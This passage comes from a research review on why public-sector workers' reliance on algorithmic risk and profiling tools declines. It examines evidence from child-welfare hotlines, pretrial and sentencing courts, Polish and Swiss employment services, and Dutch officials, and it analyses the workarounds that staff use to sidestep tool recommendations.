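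A tool's effect per consultation can fall without anyone losing trust in it. Suppose that at first the teams consult the score for 30 reports out of 100, mostly when an interested supervisor wants to see it, and it changes 3 decisions. Later, consulting the score becomes routine, and the teams do so for 60 reports out of 100, but it still changes only 3 decisions. The effect per consultation has halved because less interested people have started opening the score. This would not explain a decline in the tool's total effect on the county's decisions, which is another reason to have figures for each period.

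### Experienced and newer workers

Researchers could study repeated use more easily by comparing senior workers with newer ones at a single point in time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova, makes this comparison at a child-abuse hotline. Less experienced workers' decisions agreed more closely with the risk scores than did those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to recommend an investigation, even when the score and the other recorded features of the case were similar.

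Years in the job are a poor measure of experience with a tool, so a gap between longer-serving and newer workers does not show that people follow a score less the longer they use it. If a hotline introduces a score in 2016, then in 2018 a screener with twelve years' service and one with two have both used it for two years, but the first also spent ten years deciding without it. She may follow it less because she already had a settled way of assessing calls, and she may have done so from the day it was introduced.

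The two groups may differ in other ways too. Many people leave hotline work within a few years, and those who stay may be more confident or more cautious than those who left. Newer workers learned the job with the score on the screen, so their own judgement may have grown to resemble it. They may also find it harder to justify going against the score to a supervisor. In that case their decisions would match the score even if they had little faith in it.

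Length of service does not reliably predict how judges respond either. Stevenson and Doleac checked whether the Virginia judges who responded most to the recommendations differed in experience from the others, and found nothing robust enough to report. A proper test would follow the same workers from their first score to their five-hundredth. It would also include workers who started at different times, to separate the effects of repeated use from other changes in the office.

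### Why influence might fade

These tools often have little influence to begin with, which is part of why a decline is hard to measure and harder to explain. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have had modest effects or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Still, the possible explanations for a decline imply different patterns, and some fit the three deployments better than others.

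If distrust causes the decline, the decline should depend on each worker's experience with the tool. Of two caseworkers who started on the same day, the one whose judgement conflicted with the score more often should stop following it sooner. She should also discount the score in types of case where it has worked well for her, and continue to discount it after the agency fixes the tool's faults. None of the three studies reports how many conflicts each person had experienced, so none can show this pattern. Virginia's survey shows that distrust, or something close to it, existed among judges, but it does not link each judge's opinion to the scores that judge had seen.

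Influence could also fade because workers have learned from the tool and already decide much as it recommends. The western county's data are unusually well suited to testing this. Staff sign up for meetings as their schedules allow, so the same people can attend in the morning and the afternoon, and the data include a score for every report, even when the team could not see it. If staff had learned from the tool in the morning, their afternoon decisions should have come to agree more closely with the hidden scores. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have internalised the tool's predictions, but they do not report this comparison. They also argue that staff's contact with the tool was too infrequent and too brief for them to have learned much from it. That seems more likely, since caseworkers attended these meetings only several times a month and discussed at most four reports at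 each.

The evidence from Virginia leans against the explanation that judges had absorbed the tool's lessons. Judges who had learned to recognise low-risk defendants would have kept diverting them without consulting the tool, but the share they diverted fell. This argument would fail if sentencing became harsher for everyone over the same years. A fall in diversion among defendants above the cut-off would point to that, but Stevenson and Doleac give only an overall figure for this group, which does not show change over time.

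A tool can become less accurate as conditions change from those in the data used to build it. The western county's model was built on reports from 2010 to 2014 and went into use at the end of 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted schools and other sources of reports. Haim and Vaithianathan mention declining accuracy as a possible cause, but they assess accuracy over the whole period rather than year by year. To support this explanation, researchers would have to find that the scores ranked children less well in later months, and that teams turned away from them mainly where the ranking had got worse. Workers would also have to notice the decline. This is hard when each prediction takes two years to check, but visible signs, such as scores that plainly miss recent records, could alert them sooner.

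A rule change, by contrast, should cause a sudden shift on a known date. Kentucky's change of tool in 2013 and Virginia's new cut-off in 2004 could both have had this effect. Virginia also removed employment and other socioeconomic information from its tool in 2013, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed incarceration rates or sentence lengths. In 2009 Virginia began to consider judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. That should have made little difference to low-risk defendants, because diversion and the ordinary sentence both counted as compliant. Rule changes may therefore explain part of what happened in Kentucky and the start of the decline in Virginia, but they are unlikely to explain a slow fall in diversion over more than a decade.

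Staff turnover could produce a slow fall of that kind without anyone changing their behaviour. The judges who attended the 2002 training sessions would retire, and their successors would never learn why the box was there. Turnover cannot explain much of the early drop, because Virginia's judges serve eight-year terms and most of those in office in 2002 would still have been serving two years later, but it could matter a great deal by 2017. To show that turnover was the cause, researchers would need to find that each judge's response to the recommendations stayed level while new judges responded less. Stevenson and Doleac could identify individual judges in their data but did not follow them through time. Cheng and Chouldechova, however, found that newer hotline workers' decisions agreed more with the score. If the same were true of judges, turnover would have strengthened the tool's influence.

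The loss of novelty explains the known timing best. Attention to a new tool should fall quickly and then level off, and by about as much in offices where the tool performs well as where it performs badly. Virginia's steepest decline came straight after the first two years, and Haim and Vaithianathan report that the western county's effects came mainly in the early months. However, growing distrust can produce the same pattern. In the simple model of accumulating trust, if a worker counts each error as four, nearly all of the fall in her trust, from 0.80 to 0.60, comes within her first 100 cases.

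Reminding workers about the score would distinguish boredom from distrust better than timing does. A reminder should restore some of the score's influence if workers have merely stopped noticing it, but it should do little if they have come to expect the score to mislead them, and might even bring their objections to mind. An agency could test this cheaply by retraining a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing their decisions with those of the rest. Haim and Vaithianathan instead suggest that agencies consider stricter rules on overrides, but these could raise compliance whether the cause was boredom or distrust, so they would not show which it was.

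## Workarounds: complying on paper and deciding otherwise

A limit on overrides can change what workers record more than what they decide. In Virginia, pretrial officers interview arrested people in jail and advise the judge on whether to release them. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15 percent of a risk tool's recommendations. An officer close to the limit can leave the next recommendation unchanged and add a written comment giving the judge reasons to disregard it. The state will then count the case as agreement with the tool.

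The comment is a workaround, a practice that meets the formal requirement to use a tool while avoiding or altering its effect. Some workarounds change the information entered into the tool, and others counteract its recommendation. A worker can also run the tool, display the result and ignore it when deciding.

An open override is not a workaround, because the worker states the disagreement where the agency can count it. Correcting a mistake is not a workaround either. An officer who fixes a wrong date of birth wants the tool to have the right information, and would fix it however the recommendation changed. The Midwestern caseworkers who raised foster children's ratings to protect a placement, by contrast, chose the result first and then supplied the ratings that produced it.

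A workaround leaves the tool in place and usually depends on few people noticing, whereas organised resistance aims to change or abolish the tool, usually in public. For example, before Pennsylvania adopted a risk tool for sentencing, an association of county probation chiefs told the state's sentencing commission that the tool would be "an unnecessary burden in time, effort, and resources" (Pruss 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*).

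### Pretrial officers in Virginia

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) gives the fullest account of workarounds. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions. The first 26 were supervisors and data analysts in 11 states. The other 48 worked in Virginia, mostly as pretrial officers or their supervisors, and 16 of them were public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and saw two jails. She chose Virginia because all 35 of its pretrial agencies use the same tool and databases, which made other sources of variation easier to see.

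The tool is the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument. An officer scores the defendant on attributes including employment and history of drug abuse, and the total gives a risk level. A grid called the Praxis then combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain. Some of the information comes from state records, but the officer has to get the rest by interviewing the defendant in jail.

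Officers interpret the questions differently even when they aren't trying to change the result. One told Riley that he counts anyone who works 20 hours a week as employed, whether or not they pay tax on their earnings. A colleague in the same agency said the threshold was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. The state manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse without specifying how far back "the past" goes. Two officers could therefore honestly give the same defendant different scores. Because the questions are vague, an officer who does want a different recommendation can often find a defensible answer that produces it.

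One officer described doing this with employment and drug history. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, he said, "I will go back and play with it", changing an answer to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't. When it did, he sometimes kept the new answer, if he thought it was legitimate. This is partly repair, since he claims to keep only answers he can defend. But he looks for them only in borderline cases and only after seeing the result, so he is also choosing the evidence to fit the recommendation.

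An officer who prefers to disagree openly enters a different recommendation in the state's case-management system and justifies it in a short paragraph. Officers vary widely in how often they do this. One overrode the tool so freely that the state questioned him, though it never punished him. Another believed that applying the tool faithfully gives the best result, so nobody should override it.

The written comments make the state's count of overrides hard to interpret. Suppose an officer disagrees with 25 of 100 recommendations. She formally overrides 15 and adds discouraging comments to the other 10. The state will record that she agreed with the tool in 85 percent of cases, although she agreed in only 75 percent.

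One agency prints a disclaimer on every report saying that the software generates the recommendation automatically and that it does not reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. The agency adopted this policy after encounters in which officers felt that prosecutors blamed them personally for the tool's recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or sexual offences against children. The disclaimer allows staff to report the recommendation, as required, without endorsing it. Because it appears on every report, it does not help the judge tell a sound recommendation from a poor one.

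Workers also find ways round a tool that has no override procedure. In one jurisdiction, the head of pretrial services built a rapport with the judges, taking cake to their meetings, and arranged for her supervisors' written narratives to go into the case papers. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, which leaves local staff little chance to alter the inputs. But its pretrial officers still write reports on each defendant's finances, past conduct and drug use, and can choose what to emphasise. Riley suggests that standardising the calculation may only move the variation to a later stage.

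### Four attributes of an override

Riley calls all these practices "overrides", including those that no override form would record. She distinguishes them by four attributes. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability is whether there is a record of it, and whether the record identifies the officer. Observability concerns who can see it, such as the judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. None of the four covers the officer's motive or whether the change makes detention more likely.

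The table applies these attributes to four of the practices in Virginia. Some entries are inferences from Riley's descriptions.

| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal override | State procedure | Recorded, with a written reason | Judge, lawyers and state agency | Breaks a guideline only above 15 percent |
| Written comment | Permitted, but outside the override procedure | Recorded, but not counted as an override | Judge and lawyers | Breaks no rule |
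| Altered input | Informal | Probably only the final answer remains | Usually only the officer | Breaks a rule if the answer is false, but vague definitions make this hard to prove |
| Disclaimer | Policy of one agency | On every report, without identifying an officer | Everyone who reads the report | No known rule against it |

The formal override is the easiest of these for a state to count and limit, and the most informative, because the officer has to give a reason. A cap on formal overrides therefore encourages officers to use methods from which the state learns less. Riley shows that officers use comments in this way, but she did not compare their behaviour with a period before the cap, so we do not know how many comments would otherwise have been overrides. Her interviews also cannot show how common each practice is. Many workers acknowledged shifting the tool's inputs or outputs,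 but some of those who alter answers would presumably not admit it to a researcher.

### Police officers and judges

The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin compared resistance to algorithms among police and court staff. Brayne had observed Los Angeles police officers who used PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur, and Christin had observed judges and prosecutors who used a pretrial risk tool. According to Pruss, both groups felt that the technology could be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. They responded with foot-dragging and "data obfuscation", or manipulating a system's data to make it useless. Police might ignore the recommended locations, or interfere with the antennae on patrol cars so that managers could not listen to their conversations. Esthappan (2024) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that court staff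 sometimes adjusted a tool's inputs until the output matched their own view.

Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where a tool also helped managers supervise staff, which makes it hard to infer what the workers thought of the predictions. An officer who disables an antenna objects to being overheard. He may have no opinion about the crime forecasts, and he might follow them if managers stopped using the system to monitor him.

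Pruss studied Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which was introduced in July 2020 and which judges disregarded. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions to give a score from 0 to 18, which the judge never sees. If the score indicates a low or high risk of reconviction, the words "Additional Information" appear in a small box on the sentencing form. They are meant to prompt the judge to order a background report, which might support a different sentence.

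Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, as well as three probation officers and four current or former staff of the sentencing commission. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge did not believe the tool was in use in the county and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, and they were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so judges in general may have paid the tool even less attention.

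The judges' main reason was that the tool gave them information they were not looking for. They had settled habits about when to order a background report, and nearly half thought the reports contained little of use. A report could also take 60 days or more, during which the defendant might remain in jail. Some judges doubted the tool's fairness or objected to reducing a person to a number, but most of these concerns were secondary. Several judges wanted more data than the tool provided, and one self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the more detailed instrument already used in the county.

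Pruss concludes that distrust does not adequately explain the judges' behaviour. Her interviews support this, although judges may have found it easier to call a tool useless than to say they feared it. Organised resistance also contributed indirectly, because the commission removed the most controversial features, including the display of the score, after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. The changes made the tool less objectionable but left judges with little to consult.

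The box appears automatically and these judges may ignore it, so they were not strictly working around anything. The pretrial judges whom Esthappan studied came closer. He interviewed 27 of them in four large American courts and observed hearings in one. The judge opened most of the hearings he saw by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a decision went against the score, judges would say they had made it "despite" the score and give their reasons. One judge interrupted a lawyer who was citing a defendant's low score and ordered detention because of the weapon involved.

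The opening announcement makes the scores seem more influential than they are, but the same judges sometimes relied on them. One said that when he had no time to read a file, he turned to the page with the number. A judge may therefore cite a score for show in one hearing and rely on it in the next, depending on how much else the judge knows about the case.

### Polish job counsellors

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in the first profile, whom the system considered most employable, could mainly get help finding vacancies. Those in the second could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. The third profile excluded people from most programmes in practice, but let them keep free health insurance without having to look for work. About 2 percent of unemployed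 people were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG.

A counsellor could change the profile before approving it. Staff did so in less than 1 percent of cases, according to official data cited in the research organisation AlgorithmWatch's chapter on *Poland*. AlgorithmWatch infers from this that such systems greatly influence decisions even when they only offer suggestions. In an official evaluation, however, 44 percent of staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). This does not measure distrust, since a tool can be useless in daily work and still accurate, but it does mean that many of the people who almost never changed a profile saw little value in the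 system.

Their restraint had much to do with the conditions of the job. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why counsellors who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it. They discuss factors including ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local management, working conditions and differences in how responsible counsellors felt for the decision. According to HIIG's article, the rules also made it difficult to change a person's category. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, groups the influences on staff oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

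Counsellors could also influence a profile before the computer produced it. Eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions used information from registration. The counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska obtained the scoring rules and found, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, that each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points. A total above 22 put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 in the third.

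Suppose a jobseeker has 62 points, which would put her in the third profile. Seven of those points come from her answer that she has no chance of finding work and that the job centre should find it for her. If the counsellor instead records that she has a chance but needs support, that answer scores 0. Her total falls to 55, and she enters the second profile. The counsellor approves the computer's result, so no correction appears in the official statistics. The new answer might be more accurate, since people seldom describe their prospects in the words of a questionnaire.

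There is some evidence that counsellors did this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found "invisible discretionary practices" of working around the system without openly correcting it. HIIG's article describes three approaches. Many staff treated the computer's result as final, others treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. Open corrections were so rare that either few staff adjusted profiles or they did so mostly through the answers. The ministry kept the scoring secret from the public for years, and it is unclear how well counsellors knew how each answer was scored, but they could see which profile a set of answers produced.

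A rate below 1 percent is therefore compatible with trust, resignation and quiet adjustment. Many counsellors do seem to have let the computer decide, so adjustment may not explain most of it. But they may have done so because disagreeing was difficult, which the rate would not show either.

### From altered answers to worse scores

Altered inputs could in principle make a tool worse and so create more of the disagreements that led workers to alter them. For example, an officer who thinks a recommendation is too harsh might record an unemployed defendant as employed. The agency's records would become less accurate, and later scores that depend on them would fit people less well. Other workers would then disagree with the tool more often, and some would start altering answers too.

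Researchers have observed the first step, which the Virginia officer and the Midwestern caseworkers who raised children's ratings both described. None of these studies tracked what happened to the altered records, so the rest of the loop is inference.

The second step follows if the altered answer is false. If the question was vague, a different answer may be no less accurate than the original. Honest disagreement about whether 20 or 30 hours counts as employment could also add more noise to the records than deliberate changes do.

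The third step depends on how the tool uses old information. A Virginia officer who meets the same defendant after another arrest can ask about employment again, so a false answer doesn't have to last. A tool that takes its inputs from old records, as Allegheny County's does, could repeat an error for years. Altered answers can also affect everyone's scores if developers use them to rebuild the model.

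In a hypothetical group of 100 employed and 100 unemployed defendants, 15 of the employed and 30 of the unemployed miss a court date. Accurate records would show a difference of 15 percentage points. If officers record 20 of the unemployed defendants as employed, and those 20 are typical of the unemployed group, 6 of them miss court. The records then show a rate of 17.5 percent for defendants recorded as employed (21 of 120) and 30 percent for those recorded as unemployed (24 of 80). The difference shrinks to 12.5 points, and a model built on these records would give employment too little weight.

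The result changes if the officers are good judges of people. Suppose they choose 20 unusually reliable unemployed defendants to record as employed, and only 2 of them miss court. The rates of missed court dates are then about 14 percent for those recorded as employed (17 of 120) and 35 percent for those recorded as unemployed (28 of 80), a difference of about 21 points. The altered records predict missed court dates better than accurate ones would, because they reflect what the officers privately know about the defendants. But the model would depend on officers continuing to alter answers in the same way, and it would treat an unemployed person unfairly if her officer recorded the truth.

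The last step, an increase in conflicts, is the least certain. When an officer alters an answer, the conflict at first disappears because the recommendation now matches what the officer wanted. Any new conflicts come later and may affect other people, so the officer might become more comfortable with the tool while colleagues in another office become less so.

The loop could also occur without false records. If workers avoid open overrides, their agency sees high agreement with the tool and has less reason to look for faults, so the faults and the conflicts they cause remain. This seems more likely than the version with corrupted data because it needs only one assumption beyond what researchers have seen, which is that managers take low override rates as good news.

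### When a workaround is a sign of distrust

Workers who expect a tool to mislead them have a good reason to work around it, but people without that expectation work around tools too. Pretrial officers in one part of Virginia suspected that jail staff sometimes reported that defendants had declined an interview just to avoid arranging it. Without the interview there is no score, and judges may hold its absence against the defendant. If so, the jail staff kept the tool from being used to save themselves work, and may have had no opinion of it.

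Other officers feared the consequences of a recommendation more than they doubted it. One described to Riley always recommending against release in rape cases, so that nobody could blame the pretrial office if the person offended again. The officer preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me". This reasoning would apply even if the tool's estimates were perfect, because it would still recommend release for some people who go on to commit crimes.

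A third officer comes closer to distrust. She overrode recommendations to release homeless people who used heroin every day because she thought they would die if released. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so she may have overridden it only because her aims were different. Her overrides would be a sign of distrust if she had come to expect the tool's recommendations to work against those aims.

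The officer who tests different answers may have some trust in the tool, since he intervenes when a defendant is near the cut-off and apparently leaves the clearer cases alone. But his habit could reduce that trust over time. He occasionally sees one debatable answer turn "detain" into "release", and he may conclude that the recommendation is arbitrary. Any tool with a cut-off will behave this way for people close to it, however well it ranks the rest.

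Which recommendations a worker changes, and in which direction, would be better evidence of the motive than how many they change. Officers who fear blame would probably change recommendations mostly from release to detention, and mainly for notorious charges. Those who distrust the tool's accuracy are likely to change recommendations in both directions, especially in the kinds of case where they have seen it fail. Officers short of time would probably choose whichever option takes the least effort, which will often mean following the tool.

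If officers at the agency with the disclaimer departed from the tool mainly because they feared blame, they should have done so less often once every report said that the recommendation was not theirs. If they distrusted the tool, the disclaimer should have made little difference. Riley does not report how often they overrode it before and after the change.

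## How organisations spread and sustain distrust

The Virginia agency that printed a disclaimer on every report was protecting its officers from blame for the software's recommendations. Such blame can turn a worker against a tool even if the tool has never been wrong in her own cases. Colleagues, managers and news reports can also affect her opinion. Distrust she picks up from them is not cumulative, but it may last in an office after the people who first had reason for it have left.

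### Colleagues, managers and training

The evidence that workers pass distrust to one another is indirect. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, write that people's attitudes to decision-support tools vary with the opinions of their peers and the media. They take this from a 2020 paper by Burton, Stein and Jensen and do not show it happening in a particular office. The meetings in Douglas County show how distrust could spread, since the whole team heard when a caseworker explained why a score must be wrong. In Allegheny County, some workers still blamed public-benefit records for high scores after the county had removed those records from the model. They may have remembered the earlier version or heard about it from someone who did.

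Stories could damage trust more than experience does, because people rarely tell a colleague about an unremarkable score. Suppose ten screeners have each seen 100 scores, of which 85 were right. A new colleague who heard about all 1,000 cases would expect the tool to be right about 85 percent of the time. If each screener tells her only about the worst error they saw, she hears of ten errors and no successes. In the simple model of accumulating trust, if she counted each story as a case of her own, her starting trust would fall from 0.80 to 8 / 20, or 0.40. She would then need about 160 cases, or four months' work in Allegheny County, to get back to 0.80. A sensible newcomer would discount hearsay, so the real effect is probably smaller.

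The influence of managers is less clear. Adensamer and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christin of criminal courts and newsrooms, in which managers emphasised how effective the new systems were while employees avoided using them. Managers' enthusiasm evidently does not always spread to their staff. Their scepticism may spread more easily, since a screener whose supervisor regularly overrides the high-risk protocol has some reason to take it less seriously, but this is a guess.

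There is only weak support for the common explanation that poor training causes distrust. In Snow's interviews, people with the same training understood the same tool very differently. Poor training could still contribute to distrust by leaving gaps that colleagues fill with their own theories.

### Compulsion and blame in a Swiss employment service

The evidence on mandatory use and blame is better, though most of it concerns workers' behaviour rather than their attitudes. In 2013 the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg was trying out a tool that predicted how long each new jobseeker would take to find work. Caseworkers were supposed to complete a questionnaire covering, for example, the jobseeker's motivation and the quality of their applications. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report that caseworkers found the questionnaire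 cumbersome and repetitive, and largely refused to fill it in until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Even then, some entries were late or missing. The caseworkers complained about paperwork, so neither their refusal nor their later compliance is more than weak evidence of whether they trusted the predictions.

The service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. In an experiment within the trial, caseworkers first recorded how long they expected each jobseeker to be unemployed. They then saw the tool's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases, on a "barometer" that changed colour at 90 and 180 days. The main analysis covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers.

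Caseworkers instead did more for the jobseekers with the best prospects. They were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month when they saw a prediction of 90 days or less. Longer predictions had little effect on meetings, and the tool hardly changed how often caseworkers imposed sanctions or assigned people to programmes. Jobseekers with short predictions also found work sooner if their caseworker had seen the prediction, with no sign of lower earnings over the next two years.

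Caseworkers held extra early meetings only when the tool had recorded a prediction that the person would be unemployed for a short time. Where they saw no prediction, they did not hold more of these meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly. This counts against the explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases because such cases make their results look good.

Arni and Körtner's explanation is blame. Without a prediction, a supervisor who sees a long spell of unemployment cannot easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. A short prediction removes the second excuse. Their model assumes that the supervisor expects the case to end within κ*p* days, where *p* is the predicted duration and κ is the leeway allowed. If the caseworker expects the jobseeker to need *b* days without extra help, she has to shorten that time by a proportion of

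1 − κ*p* / *b*

to avoid blame. Suppose κ is 1 and she expects 100 days. A prediction of 120 days puts her under no pressure. With a prediction of 80 days, she has to cut the time by a fifth, which may be feasible. With a prediction of 20 days she would have to cut it by four fifths, and may decide that she will miss the target whatever she does. Effort should therefore rise most when the target is demanding but within reach. This matches the data, in which the increase in meetings was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell.

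The explanation is plausible because the Swiss government judges employment offices on measures such as how quickly people return to work. In a survey that Arni and Körtner cite, 23 percent of caseworkers had written targets linked to these measures, and another 57 percent had no formal targets but discussed the measures with supervisors. But Arni and Körtner built the model to explain results they already had, and they did not measure blame. They also did not ask caseworkers whether they thought early meetings most help people who are close to finding a job, which may also have influenced them. Hiding the predictions from supervisors in a random half of offices would be a good test. If fear of blame caused the extra meetings, they should disappear in those offices.

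The experiment shows that a tool can change what workers do without much changing their minds. Three months later, caseworkers had revised their expectations only slightly more in cases where they had seen a prediction, although by then they had also learned a good deal from the cases themselves. They were right not to revise them much, because the predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. If the blame account is correct, caseworkers were working to meet nearly arbitrary deadlines.

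A caseworker in that position would have good reason to think the tool worked against her, but the study did not measure whether any caseworkers came to think so. Much may depend on what the tool displays. A recommendation can protect a judge, but a forecast of the outcome does not protect a caseworker in the same way, because her supervisor can compare it with what happened. Adensamer and colleagues add that employees usually remain responsible for their decisions but have no say in whether to adopt the tool.

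### A Danish test of fatigue and cynicism

*Creating a workforce of fatigued cynics?* (Döring, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2024) tested part of the idea that each new IT project wears staff down a little further, until they distrust whatever comes next. In a randomised trial, a Danish unemployment insurance fund introduced a decision-support tool for counselling newly unemployed people. The researchers predicted that the tool would increase employees' change fatigue (weariness with repeated reorganisation) and cynicism towards change (the belief that reforms will come to nothing), but found no evidence that it did.

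This result is evidence against the idea that any new tool adds to accumulated resentment. Random assignment also makes it better evidence about cause than interviews with already disillusioned people. However, the trial tested only one tool. Fatigue and cynicism about change are also different from distrust of a tool, since a counsellor can be tired of reorganisations and still find a score reliable.

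Exploratory analyses suggested that there might be smaller effects that the overall result did not show, or effects that varied with employees' years of service. Long-serving staff have usually been through more IT projects, so a difference by length of service could mean that distrust accumulates. It could also reflect age or settled habits, because the trial randomised the tool and not length of service. Searching through subgroups also often turns up differences by chance. A more direct test would record how many earlier projects each employee had been through and how those projects had ended.

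The Danish result is easier to reconcile with the narrower view that distrust comes from particular bad experiences rather than from change itself. The dashboard user Snow interviewed had complained repeatedly about old data and seen nothing improve. An employee whose last three systems worked tolerably well has no comparable grievance to add to.

### Dutch officials after the childcare benefits scandal

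News of a scandal can reach thousands of officials at once, including many who have never used the tool. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to flag applications for childcare benefits as high-risk, and officials then checked these by hand. The authority wrongly accused families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The national data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

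*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three experiments in which participants acted as members of a school board that had to dismiss one of three teachers. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe. The researchers told a random half of them that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that human consultants had. In the second and third experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for half of the participants and a typical Dutch one for the rest.

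The table gives the share of participants who followed the score by dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
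| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Most people in all three experiments trusted the written evaluation over the score. Citizens treated scores from algorithms and consultants about equally, but civil servants were only about half as likely to follow a score if they believed it came from an algorithm. Citizens were somewhat harsher on the teacher with the Moroccan surname, though this result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Civil servants were more lenient towards her.

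Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the most plausible reason is that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the dangers of algorithms. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked about algorithms in government. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

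The comparison by familiarity is weaker support than it seems. The published figures imply that about 4 percent of the remaining officials followed the algorithm and 8 to 9 percent followed the consultants. That gap is wider, but so few people followed either kind of advice that the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Officials who knew about government algorithms may have differed from the others in other ways.

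The main difficulty is that no civil servants took part before the scandal. Citizens and civil servants responded to the surname so differently that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two groups differ in many ways besides when they took part. Civil servants may have more training in treating people equally. They may also have wanted to appear fair, especially because they answered through a panel linked to the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider both possibilities and find them less convincing, partly because other research has found discrimination among trained professionals.

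Officials were lenient towards the Moroccan-Dutch teacher even when the scores came from human consultants. In that case 7.1 percent dismissed her, compared with 10.7 percent who dismissed the teacher with a Dutch surname. They were about as wary of a low score for her from people as from an algorithm, so their leniency also does not look like distrust of software. It fits the suggestion that they were alert to discrimination, or to seeming to discriminate. Their lower reliance on the algorithm in general is better evidence of distrust. Because the researchers randomised the source of the score, this result is unlikely to come from differences between the officials who saw each version. The experiment cannot show whether the scandal caused the lower reliance, or whether it lasted beyond that February.

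### From one tool to the next

Public anger about one algorithm can stop work on others. In March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, published a briefing based on six years of its work in the public sector. According to Allott (2025), in *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*, public servants told the institute that agencies had shelved several AI projects after teenagers protested against the algorithm used to assign A-level grades during the pandemic. The managers responsible may have feared more protests without doubting the software. The briefing also reports that some frontline professionals have been reluctant to use tools they did not consider "defensible and legitimate". Their reluctance could come from their judgement of the tool itself or from their memory of an earlier one.

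In the experiment with three successive tasks, about three tenths of a difference in opinion carried over from one task to the next. As a rough guide, this means that a worker who trusted an old tool 40 points less than her colleague would start about 12 points lower with a new one, at 0.68 instead of 0.80. If the new tool is right in 95 of their first 100 cases and both women count every case equally, their trust ends up at 0.93 and 0.94. Inherited distrust should therefore fade quickly in people who use the new tool and can see when it is right. It could last much longer in someone who refuses to try it or cannot check its output.

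Social workers' reactions to AI transcription suggest that staff can judge a new kind of tool on its merits. Social Work England found that transcription software was among the most common AI tools in social work. A later study by the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted 39 social workers in 17 British local authorities. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that they were "overwhelmingly enthusiastic", although the institute's earlier research had found that data-driven tools conflicted with professional judgement. The new tools saved time on paperwork and did not tell social workers what to decide about a family. Social workers also had considerable freedom to choose when to use them.

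This is evidence against a general distrust of anything called AI, but it does not rule out distrust carrying over from one tool to another. The study's participants had experience of transcription tools, so it would have missed anyone who had refused to try them because of an earlier system. Some participants may never have worked with a risk score, and so would have had no distrust of one to carry over.

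The social workers did find errors in the new tools. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a transcript that "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned suicide. Other records contained wrong names, and one child's file included a conversation about someone's cat. A social worker who becomes wary after finding such a mistake is reacting to the current tool, regardless of what she thought of the previous one.

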